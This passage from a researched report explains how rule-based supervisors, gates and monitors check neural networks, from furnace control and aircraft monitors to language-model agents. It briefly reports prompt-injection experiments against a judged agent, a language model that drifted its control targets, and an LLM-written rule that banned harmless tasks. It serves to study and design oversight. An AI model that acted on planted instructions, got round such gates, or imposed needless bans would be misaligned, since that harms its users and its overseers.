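The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not that it is common. The car still drove poorly at the end of its training, and with normal traffic the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 is too small to mean much. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first, so training helped over the longer run. But Terrosi and colleagues are right that engineers cannot assume the effect is absent when they argue that a system is safe. They conclude that engineers need to test the network and the monitor together after every change.

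The number of interventions can be a misleading measure of safety when the network changes. After the furnace's retraining, interventions would fall from 7 to 0.4 in 10,000 demands, more than seventeenfold, but the system would become less than twice as safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists frequent activation of a safety filter as a sign of shrinking safety margins, which is sensible while the network stays the same.

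Monitors that look for signs of trouble inside the network depend especially on its current version. Dario and colleagues define a network's model scope as the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough, and retraining changes that set. To keep up, the fuzzy monitor of Salvi and colleagues updates its rules from new examples of the network's successes and mistakes. But the updated monitor needs testing too, and a better network makes fewer mistakes for it to learn from.

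A perfect supervisor does not have this problem, because it stops every dangerous output whatever the network has learned. If p_B is 1 in 100, it remains 1 in 100 after retraining, and only p_A needs a new estimate. This is a strong practical reason to prefer a simple rule based on a direct measurement over a monitor that catches most errors, at least for hazards where such a rule exists.

### When the supervisor acts wrongly

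A supervisor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such false alarms by giving the monitor two probabilities of imperfection, p_B1 for failing to act and p_B2 for acting unnecessarily. For a monitor that watches a continuously running channel, the bounds are rates per hour or per year:

- missed failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × p_B1
- unnecessary actions ≤ M₂ + F_B × p_B2

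F_A is the rate at which the main channel fails dangerously, and F_B is the rate at which the monitor would act unnecessarily if it were imperfect in that respect. M₁ and M₂ are the contributions of anything the main channel and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

A failure is missed only if the main channel fails and the monitor is imperfect, so even a modest p_B1 of 1 in 1,000 reduces the risk considerably. But the monitor alone can cause an unnecessary action by being wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if such an action is dangerous, p_B2 may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless extensive testing shows that F_B is small.

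American Airlines Flight 903 had this kind of failure on 12 May 1997. The pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll rate above that threshold as physically implausible and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. It triggered a reset of the bus, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank during the recovery.

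The monitor had done what its designers specified, so it was not imperfect by Littlewood and Rushby's definition. The fault was in the rule, a rate check much like the furnace's limit on how fast the temperature can change. Such a rule may be right on one demand and wrong on another, so Littlewood and Rushby say its fidelity has to be measured as a reliability, not as perfection. The problem of difficult demands then returns, because an emergency can cause the extreme readings and also make a false alarm most harmful.

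Designers who try to suppress false alarms can disable the protection. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled transfers could not send its commands to the pumps. The aircraft had two such computers, and a faulty health check had put this one in control. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, since the computers normally had better data. They would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false ones.

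Terrosi and colleagues excluded accidents caused by the monitor from their experiment. Their monitor raised a false alert in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's steps, or roughly two to six times a minute at ten steps per second. If each alert had triggered hard braking, other cars might have hit the vehicle from behind. The finding that the monitor made every version of the car safer therefore holds only because the experiment left out such accidents.

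On the furnace, an unnecessary cut in the fuel supply mainly costs money. Suppose the network would overheat the melt twice a year, at €1 million each time, and the supervisor prevents 70% of these accidents. It then saves €1.4 million a year. If each unnecessary cut costs €20,000, the supervisor saves more than it costs if it makes fewer than 70 a year. After the retraining, the network would overheat the melt only 0.4 times a year, and the supervisor would prevent only 20% of those accidents. The saving falls to €80,000 a year, and the supervisor loses money if it makes more than four unnecessary cuts a year.

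*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor makes any network safe but useless if it warns about everything.

False alarms also affect how people treat the supervisor. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1% of sound outputs. In 100,000 demands before the retraining, it raises 70 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 15 is genuine. After the retraining, it raises only 4 genuine alarms and still about 1,000 false ones, so about 1 in 250 is genuine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload, incomplete coverage, wrong thresholds and out-of-date information as ways monitors fail. Operators who learn that nearly every alarm is false may ignore the alarms or switch the supervisor off.

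That can cancel the benefit of a sensitive setting. If the supervisor that catches 70% of dangerous outputs is switched off by operators a fifth of the time, it catches only 56% overall. A more tolerant supervisor that caught 60% would then be safer, if it raised so few false alarms that nobody switched it off.

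## Who checks the rules, and what do safety standards accept?

A simple rule that may well be perfect makes a system's safety much easier to calculate, but somebody has to justify believing that the rule may be perfect. A supervisor therefore moves much of the burden of proof from the neural network to the rules. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who says that rules obtained by studying people turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. He says developers then usually add a new rule for each case the old ones don't handle, and end up with a program whose behaviour is hard to predict.

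### A minimum the rules must guarantee

Testing a program requires knowing what counts as a failure, but expert systems often have no precise requirements. Rushby suggested writing two requirements for each system. The desired competency is how well the program should perform, which may be no more precise than "as well as the factory's experts". The minimum competency is how badly it may perform, and this can often be exact. For example, one program planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could define the best plan, but the aircraft had to stay balanced while heavy equipment moved inside it and dropped out by parachute. A second program could check any plan by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage.

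Engineers can sometimes prove that a rule base meets its minimum requirement. Rushby's example is a toy expert system that packs groceries into bags that may break at 30 pounds. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small ones up to 2. A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items. Testing every order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs, but a proof needs only two steps:

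1. An empty bag is safe.
2. No rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one.

The rules for large and medium items pass because they stop at 6 × 4 = 24 pounds and 12 × 2 = 24 pounds, respectively. The rule for small items fails because it adds them to any bag that is not full, and 15 small items can already weigh 30 pounds. The reasoning is the same as for the recoverable set in Simplex, applied to rules instead of a controller.

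A proof that rules meet a requirement does not show that the requirement is right. Rushby mentions a claim that British ships' radar in the Falklands War did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because it identified them as the weapons of an ally, France. Whether or not this happened, the rule "allied weapons are friendly" would pass any test of logic. As a safeguard, Rushby suggested an overriding rule that anything with its fire-control radar locked on to the ship is hostile, whatever the other signs.

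### Contradictions, repeats and gaps

Programs for checking rule bases date from the early expert systems. They look for several kinds of defect:

- *Contradictory rules* have the same condition but opposite conclusions.
- *Redundant rules* have the same condition, and one conclusion already includes the other.
- A *subsumed rule* repeats another with an extra condition. "Above 1,550 °C and pressure rising, cut the fuel" adds nothing to "above 1,550 °C, cut the fuel".
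- *Circular rules* form a chain that leads back to its own starting point.
- *Missing rules* leave some combination of conditions without a conclusion.

In a non-fuzzy rule base, redundant and subsumed rules are harmless at first, but they become dangerous when someone changes one copy of a rule and forgets the other.

Most early checkers compared rules two at a time, which is not enough. Suppose the supervisor of the steel furnace has these four rules:

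- IF the window is dirty OR the power has dipped, THEN the camera is suspect.
- IF the thermocouple has drifted OR the power has dipped, THEN the thermocouple is suspect.
- IF the camera is suspect, THEN control the fuel from the thermocouple.
- IF the thermocouple is suspect, THEN do not control the fuel from the thermocouple.

Each rule is sensible alone, but after a power dip the rules together require the supervisor both to use the thermocouple and not to use it. A pairwise check misses this conflict because no two rules have the same condition. Rushby gives an abstract example of the same kind and describes a method by Bellman and Walter that detects it. For each pair of incompatible conclusions, the checker collects all the conditions that lead to each one and tests whether a condition from each set can be true at the same time. Here it would test whether "dirty or dipped" and "drifted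 or dipped" can both be true. They can after a power dip, and also when the window is dirty and the thermocouple has drifted. The rule writer never decided what to do when both instruments are suspect, and the obvious answer is to cut the fuel.

A similar calculation finds gaps in the rules. In one rule base that Bellman and Walter analysed, the rules for one situation covered readings above 6 and below 6, but not a reading of exactly 6. Rushby gave the problem to a theorem prover, which could not prove that the rules covered every case. After Rushby changed one "less than" to "less than or equal to", the proof took a couple of seconds.

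The checker also has to account for how the expert system runs its rules. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" and "if p and r then not q" are consistent, because both hold whenever p is false, but in a running system they conflict when p and r are both true. Rushby complained that none of the checking tools defined consistency precisely, and Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) developed a formal definition in a follow-up for NASA.

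Even a consistent rule base can be wrong about the world. Rushby describes a comparison by Pearce of two expert systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of the electrical equipment. The checker found no problems in these rules, and the system diagnosed all 14 faults and took half as long to develop. Fourteen simulated faults are a small test, but the result supports Rushby's view that checkers treat the symptoms of bad rules and not the cause. However, a mistake in the model can affect many generated rules at once. If engineers also train the neural network on simulations from that model, the network and its supervisor share the mistake.

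Developers still have to test the rules by running them. When several rules apply at once, the program must choose which to use first, and the order can change the result. Rushby recommended repeating each test with every ordering strategy the software offers. Testers should also change the inputs slightly to look for sudden jumps in the output, and rerun the old tests after every modification.

### Too many rules to read

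A supervisor with four inputs and five fuzzy sets for each has 5⁴ = 625 combinations, each needing a rule. An expert who spent one minute on each rule could review them all in about ten and a half hours. But 625 rules form 195,000 pairs, which would take more than 3,000 hours to check at the same speed. Even that would miss contradictions like the one in the power-dip example, which took four rules to produce. It is hard to argue that a rule base of this size is perfect.

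Dividing the rules into groups can reduce the number needed. If two inputs describe the melt and two describe the health of the sensors, 25 rules can grade the melt, another 25 can grade the sensors, and a final 25 can combine the two grades, for a total of 75 rules instead of 625. Rushby describes a method by Froscher and Jacob that requires a written statement about every fact that passes from one group to another. An engineer can then change one group without understanding the rest, as long as those statements remain true. However, the final rules receive only the two grades, so they cannot respond to a specific combination of inputs, such as high pressure and a drifting thermocouple.

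Experts also need an organised way to review the rules. Rushby proposed a walk-through, in which a moderator, a subject expert, the engineer who wrote the rules and a tester read them in detail. Rushby expected the group to learn most by examining the model of the plant behind the rules, because individual rules resemble low-level instructions in a computer program. The Plymouth obstetricians agreed only modestly with one another, which suggests that the group should include more than one expert.

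### Checking fuzzy rules as a surface

Fuzzy rules are harder to check because several usually act at once and the output is a blend. In the earlier example, one rule set the fuel valve to 90% for a LOW temperature and another set it to 20% for a HIGH one, which gave 48% at 1,560 °C. Now suppose someone enters the LOW rule twice by accident. The copy counts as a separate rule, and with the same memberships (0.4 for LOW and 0.6 for HIGH) the output becomes

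(0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 90) / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 84 / 1.4 = 60%.

A repeated rule would change nothing in a sharp rule base. Here it opens the fuel valve by another 12 percentage points.

Contradictions are also harder to notice in a fuzzy system. If someone adds the rule "IF the temperature is HIGH, THEN open the valve to 90%" alongside the existing rule that opens it to 20%, a sharp system would issue two incompatible commands, which software can detect. At 1,600 °C, the fuzzy system averages the two and opens the valve to 55%, an ordinary setting that supplies far too much fuel for such a hot melt.

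Engineers therefore need to check the output across the whole range of inputs. With two inputs, they can plot it as a surface and inspect it for unexpected hills and holes. With four, a computer can evaluate the rules at 100 values of each input, or 100 million points in all. At every point it can test three things:

- The valve setting is within the limit for that temperature.
- The valve does not open further when the temperature rises and nothing else changes.
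- At least one rule applies strongly enough for the output to mean something.

A narrow spike could still lie between two points. The interval calculations used to verify neural networks can check the space between them, and are much easier here than for a camera image because there are only four inputs. This check works equally well for 75 or 625 rules, but someone still has to supply the limits.

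### From hazard to rule

Logical checks cannot reveal a hazard that the rules leave out. Engineers look for such omissions by tracing each hazard to the rules that control it. The IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), the report of a specialists' meeting, recommends a traceability matrix that links every item in a knowledge base to a design document or a named expert.

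For the furnace, such a matrix might link the hazard "melt overheats" to the 1,550 °C rule, the thermocouple that supplies the reading, the document that set the limit, and the test that confirmed the fuel cut. The hazard "wet scrap enters the melt" would have an empty row if the plant had no moisture sensor. Tracing rules back to hazards can also reveal a rule that matches no hazard. Such a rule may be left over from an old problem, and it may be causing false alarms.

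Suppose a manager asks to raise the limit from 1,550 °C to 1,570 °C because the supervisor cuts the fuel too often. An engineer can use the matrix to find the document that the 1,550 °C figure came from, and check whether the extra 20 °C is spare or allows for the thermocouple's delay. Without that record, the people who approve the change would have only the manager's complaint as evidence.

The IAEA's specialists also wanted plants to keep every version of the knowledge base, with a signature for each completed verification step, and to record the learned state of any neural network. Plants should store the advice the system gave operators, along with the system's state at the time, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Because retraining the network can change which errors a supervisor catches, it makes sense to approve each version of the network together with a specific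 version of the rules.

Even with these precautions, the specialists did not recommend knowledge-based systems for direct control in safety-related situations. They expected that it would take some time for anyone to make an acceptable case for expert systems in safety-critical uses. A regulator would ask, for instance, whether the system was the operator's only source of advice and what would happen if the operator followed bad advice. The Elektra safety bag was already checking railway commands, so a rule-based system could win approval, at least in an industry with exact specifications and an obvious safe state.

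### What IEC 61508 allows

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems and grades their functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* interprets it as allowing a neural network to serve as a safety bag and allowing networks in safety-critical systems only at SIL 1, but neither interpretation quite fits the standard's text.

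The 2000 edition of Part 7, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), defines a safety bag as an external monitor built to a different specification and run on an independent computer. Its only function is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The entry does not mention neural networks. The misunderstanding may come from its one reference, a 1980s conference paper titled *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*. Elektra's safety bag, from the same decade, was an expert system.

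A separate entry covers "artificial intelligence fault correction". It describes AI systems that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. This also sounds much more like an expert system than a neural network. In the standard's first edition, Part 3 gives these grades:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
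| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended |
| AI fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended |

A developer may still use a technique graded "not recommended" but has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. The second edition, published in 2010, kept the grades for AI and renamed the safety bag a "diverse monitor".

The grades therefore do not determine whether a network may estimate a furnace's temperature. Kurd and colleagues' practical conclusion was still nearly right, but for a different reason, because much of Part 3 assumes that developers have a specification to verify against, and an image network lacks one.

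The standard requires the hardware and software of a supervisor used as a safety bag to qualify for the appropriate SIL. For the furnace, this favours a thermocouple rule on its own small controller over several hundred fuzzy rules on the computer that runs the network.

A designer might want to justify using a commercial rule engine by its service record. Part 7 sets conditions for this, including an unchanged specification, at least a year of service and no safety-related failures. The engine needs 300 runs to support a claim of less than 1 failure in 100 demands with 95% confidence, and 690,000 runs for less than 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. Under the standard, a period without hardware faults does not prove the self-test that detects them. By the same reasoning, a supervisor may run for years without building a record of catching dangerous errors if the network below it makes none.

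### Newer guidance for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is more recent and deals directly with AI under conventional supervision. It came out on 8 January 2024 and was still current in August 2026. As the certification company Nemko points out, it is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not mandatory requirements. The full text, reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

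TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The report then considers how the system uses the AI. The levels that matter most for a supervised network are these:

- *Level A1*: the AI is part of the safety system and can make its decisions automatically.
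- *Level C*: the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
- *Level D*: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour.

At Level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, and the network may continue to learn in service. At the other levels, learning must happen during development, and the report offers no sufficient method for Class III.

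A network's level in this classification depends heavily on how separate it is from the supervisor. Suppose the furnace network sets the fuel valve, and an independent thermocouple rule cuts the fuel when necessary. A worse network makes the rule act more often, which is the report's example of Level C. To argue for Level D, the designer would have to show that the rule remains adequate whatever the network does. If the supervisor uses a second neural network to decide when to cut the fuel, that second network is at Level A1.

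TR 5469 describes three architectures, any one of which may be enough: a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, a supervisor that keeps the AI within limits, and several AI components that vote. Developers may use AI for the monitor, but they must then consider how independent it is of the network it checks. They should also establish which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear during operation, how well the monitor performs and how it responds.

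The report warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI only imitates the limiter. If a valve must stay between 38% and 40%, for instance, the network has almost nothing to decide. Fixed output limits also suit few systems that respond slowly. The report points to mathematical methods much like the recoverable set for these systems.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing by the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the project was still in draft in 2026, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April. Until Part 1 is published, a furnace designer can cite TR 5469 in a safety case but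 cannot claim to comply with it.

### Aviation and a collision-avoidance design

Aviation already has a standard for this kind of supervision. The standards organisation ASTM issued F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It describes run-time assurance, which is very close to Simplex. The supervised function may be a neural network or any other software too complex to certify in the usual way.

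Aviation regulators have moved more slowly on networks that must themselves be trusted. The European regulator, EASA, published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA expects learning to stop before approval. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that also distinguishes networks fixed before service from those that keep learning.

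The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows how a design could combine verification with supervision. It advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn. The version researchers usually study chooses among five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers calculated the best choices in advance and stored them in tables. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the tables needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, while 45 small neural networks trained to reproduce them needed less than 3 megabytes. The networks fit easily on a small aircraft, but they do not copy the tables exactly.

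*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid in which neural networks replace the tables wherever engineers can verify the networks, and a safety net covers the remaining regions. For example, engineers could divide all possible encounters into boxes, each covering a small range of distances, angles and speeds. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that the network's advice always agrees with what the tables allow there. The network handles the boxes where the proof succeeds, and the safety net handles those where it fails or takes too long. The simplest safety net is the part of the original tables that covers those boxes. In flight, a small piece of software only has to determine which box the encounter is in.

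Engineers have already found the regions where a bad answer is possible, so this switch does not have to detect one. A failed proof increases the memory needed but does not reduce safety. If verification succeeded for 90% of 2 gigabytes of tables, for example, the aircraft would still have to carry about 200 megabytes.

The approach works because the tables specify the right output for every input, a specification the furnace network lacks. ACAS Xu also has only a few inputs, all with known physical meanings. The proof does not show whether the tables' advice is good, and a wrong measurement of the other aircraft's position can cause errors in both the network and the safety net.

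### What firms do

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, requires a risk assessment for AI that affects health and safety, with controls that reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Most British industrial users of AI do not have to use any particular architecture.

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of what firms do. It analysed 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, from the HSE collection mentioned earlier. An anonymous online survey between August and November 2024 supplied 150 of them, and most of the rest came from HSE staff. A language model sorted the descriptions into categories and was right for about 84% of a sample. About 21% of the uses involved controlling plant or equipment.

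Firms reported using many of the controls described so far. Some run a conventional safety system in parallel with the AI, some shut the equipment down or switch to a fallback when they detect an error, and some require a person to approve safety-critical outputs. Some respondents cited TR 5469. But Chambers and colleagues do not report how many firms use each control or how well it works. The respondents chose to take part and varied greatly in how much they knew about AI, so the survey cannot show how common supervision is.

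Explicit expert systems have almost disappeared from these uses and remain only in a few drone applications, typically to analyse flight logs. But conventional interlocks and shutdown systems also follow rules, though firms may not think of them as expert systems.

In some cases, AI has taken over the supervisor's job. On certain refuse lorries, an AI system stops the bin lift when it detects a worker in the danger zone. If the system misses the worker, the lift can move. A camera that looks for wet scrap has the same weakness. Some firms also use AI to set the fill limits in process plants as conditions change. A supervisor that enforced those limits would depend on the AI for its rules.

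Many buyers may not know they have such an arrangement. The type of AI was recorded as "don't know" for 23.5% of the computer-vision uses. Chambers and colleagues suggest that firms often buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain a neural network. These firms are unlikely to have asked what conditions the network was tested in, or what should happen when it is wrong.

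## What changes when the network plans as well as perceives?

In the furnace example, the neural network estimated a temperature and the rules determined what to do about it. Newer networks can make that decision too. A language model could read the temperature, the production schedule and the operators' notes, and propose running the fuel valve at 80% for ten minutes. An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into a path for the car. The rules then only accept or reject the network's decision instead of producing their own.

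When the network outputs a command such as a valve setting, the supervisor has little left to interpret. Checking gets easier in one way, since a rule can test a command regardless of why the network chose it. But a planner can propose many more things than a temperature estimator can report, and the rules have to cover all of them.

### A language model on a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this arrangement on a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. The top product should contain 99% of the lighter liquid and the bottom product only 1%. The column is a standard test case because it is hard to control: an adjustment that improves one product disturbs the other. The study compared four controllers:

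- *PID control* uses ordinary feedback loops with fixed targets for the two products.
- *Model predictive control (MPC)* uses a linear model of the column to calculate the best adjustments in advance.
- *The language model*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes new targets for the two products every five minutes, and MPC carries them out.
- *The gated language model* is the same, except that every proposal has to pass a gate.

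The language model occupies the place that Årzén gave to an expert system, above a numerical controller, and the rules now sit above the language model. The gate handles each proposal in four steps:

1. It copies the current state of the simulated column.
2. It runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed doesn't change.
3. It checks the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators.
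4. If the copy breaks a limit or the simulation fails, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last targets it accepted.

The gate also logs the limit that caused each block and the margin to all nine limits.

Rosenthal first compared the ungated language model with MPC at 16 operating points, which combined four feed rates (0.8 to 1.2 times normal) with four feed compositions. In one task, the column started with settings for normal conditions and had to reach its specification at the new operating point. In the other, it started on specification and had to stay there when the feed changed. The table shows the accumulated error at the 95th percentile, so lower is better.

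| Task | MPC | Language model with MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Stay there after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model was much better than MPC at moving the column to a new operating point, but about ten times worse at holding it there. Its advantage in the first task is less certain than it looks in the table. MPC's linear model becomes inaccurate far from normal conditions, and Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear version, which might have handled them better. About 416 of the language model's 800 runs in that task also failed to finish, so the result may partly reflect which runs did. A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, finished only 33 of 800 runs. In the second task, Nemotron was also worse than MPC, but only by a factor of about two.

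Rosenthal also tested the language model directly above the PID loops, without MPC, at the normal operating point. In all four scenarios with a disturbance, this setup's error was 1.8 to 8 times that of the PID loops with fixed targets.

The language model's worst failures came from an instruction to minimise the accumulated error, because the prompt did not define that error. At one operating point, a 20% increase in feed pushed the products off specification, and in 6 of 10 runs the language model adopted the drifting purity as its new target. The gate reduced the median error there from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77. One product that is off by 1 percentage point for an hour adds 0.6 to this error.

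The gate limited the damage but did not undo it. Each early step of the drift was harmless for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had drifted too. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification by the end of the hour. A Simplex supervisor would have tested whether a fallback could still recover the column. Adding one sentence to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs and cut the median error to 0.13 without any gate. This worked better than the gate, but Rosenthal could write the sentence only after seeing the failure.

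In a larger test with 200 gated runs at four operating points, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a proposal that departed from the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier target to keep | 51 |

Of the 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the top product's target purity and upper safety limit were both 99%. After a disturbance, the conventional controller settled up to 0.06 percentage points above the target, which the gate treated as a violation, although a slightly purer product is not dangerous. At one operating point with a low feed rate, where the language model had behaved well, the gate rejected the specification itself in the first cycle and ended all 50 runs.

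At the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of every 12 proposals in three of the five scenarios. The column then ran on fixed targets, and the language model had no further influence. As a result, the error after a drop in feed fell from 0.198 to 0.061, because the language model's proposals had been making it worse. A target slightly inside the limit, such as 98.9%, would probably have prevented most of the unnecessary blocks, but Rosenthal did not test one.

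Rosenthal acknowledges that the study covers a single simulated column and depends heavily on one language model. The gate's 100% detection rate was guaranteed, because the same simulation was used to make the decisions and to grade them. That simulation was also an exact copy of the column the gate protected, an advantage no real plant offers. Rosenthal recommends conventional control for everyday regulation and a gated language model only for moving to new operating points, but has not tested that combination.

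### Rules for software agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to send email or move money. Its actions are often easier to check than its conversation, because it has to express each one as a call with named fields, such as a recipient and an amount. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a rule language for such calls. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response:

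```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The program asks the user for confirmation before any transfer to someone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or make the language model re-evaluate the action, although this last option returns the decision to a network.

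Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky requests to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Most of the unflagged programs were harmless because they came from two categories, containing 58 programs, in which the agent had not written the risky code. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they tested, so the rules could perform much worse on unforeseen risks.

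The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a typical run of the agent took 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the files that appeared in the examples and missed similar ones, while others were too broad. One rule banned the robot from pouring anything, even water on a houseplant.

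*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The paper then compared agents that had the rules only in their prompt with agents whose tools also enforced them.

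| Agent | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement necessarily eliminated these violations, because the researchers counted only those the code could detect. A more informative result is that the agents completed no fewer tasks. The improvements were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants, but not for the airline agents. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agents, since they explained why a call had failed and let the agents try a permitted alternative.

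The 74% probably overstates what rules can do for agents in general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, and 85% of them stated no checkable requirement. Some had only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of "unsafe". The airline and in-car requirements came from the few benchmarks that stated checkable rules, and a language model wrote the medical ones. All three agents also had a narrow task and a fixed set of tools, whereas an agent that can do anything on a computer has no comparable list of actions to write rules about.

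### Rules that need a judge

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an assistant that handles email and payments to separate what a gate can guarantee from what it can only estimate. A gate can fully check a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. If the cap is €1,000, a gate that keeps a running total accepts two transfers of €400 to the same person and blocks a third. A €1,000 limit on single transfers would allow all three, much as the distillation gate accepted a series of individually harmless targets.

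A gate can enforce a rule only if an identifiable action would break it. Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A missing confirmation may still come, so there is never a particular action to block. The gate also can't withdraw a payment that has already gone out.

Even a checkable rule may be hard to analyse in advance. Ray proves that if a rule language allows two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a rule would ever block anything. Designers can avoid this problem by using counters that only rise and comparing each with a fixed number, which is enough for spending caps.

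A rule is harder to check when its condition depends on meaning. Ray's assistant must not email personal data to people outside an approved list. Code can check the list, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal data generally takes another neural network as a judge. "Do not mislead the user" is even harder to check. An entirely true statement can still mislead, so the judge would have to assess what is true, what the user already believes and what the user will conclude.

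Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce:

- keeping to a certain tone or style
- not making up information
- following a set order of steps in a conversation
- anything that depends on common sense, such as recognising whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation

Designers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. For example, code could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but a customer who asks for "my money back" would get no compensation.

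When a network acts as judge, the supervisor must trade misses against false alarms. Ray proves that no rule or wrapper applied to the judge's score can improve on the best trade-off that the judge's information allows. In one test, 23 judges separated harmful instructions from ordinary ones. A threshold meant to keep one judge's misses below 10% blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions, partly because only about 17 harmful examples were available to set it, so it had to be strict. Adding a few misleading words to the text raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

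Judges can make an agent much less useful. Ray tested a small agent on 949 tasks with hostile instructions planted in material the agent would read. A strict judge cut the share of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of the calls and left completed tasks at 24%, but the drop in successful attacks, to 3.2%, was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no such loss with exact rules, although their agents and tasks were different.

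When no exact rule is available, developers use learned classifiers to block unsafe actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to recognise certain unsafe actions by its models during testing. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a rule-based wrapper, the classifier sits between the model and its actions and can stop them, but it uses a neural network instead of fixed rules to decide which ones to stop.

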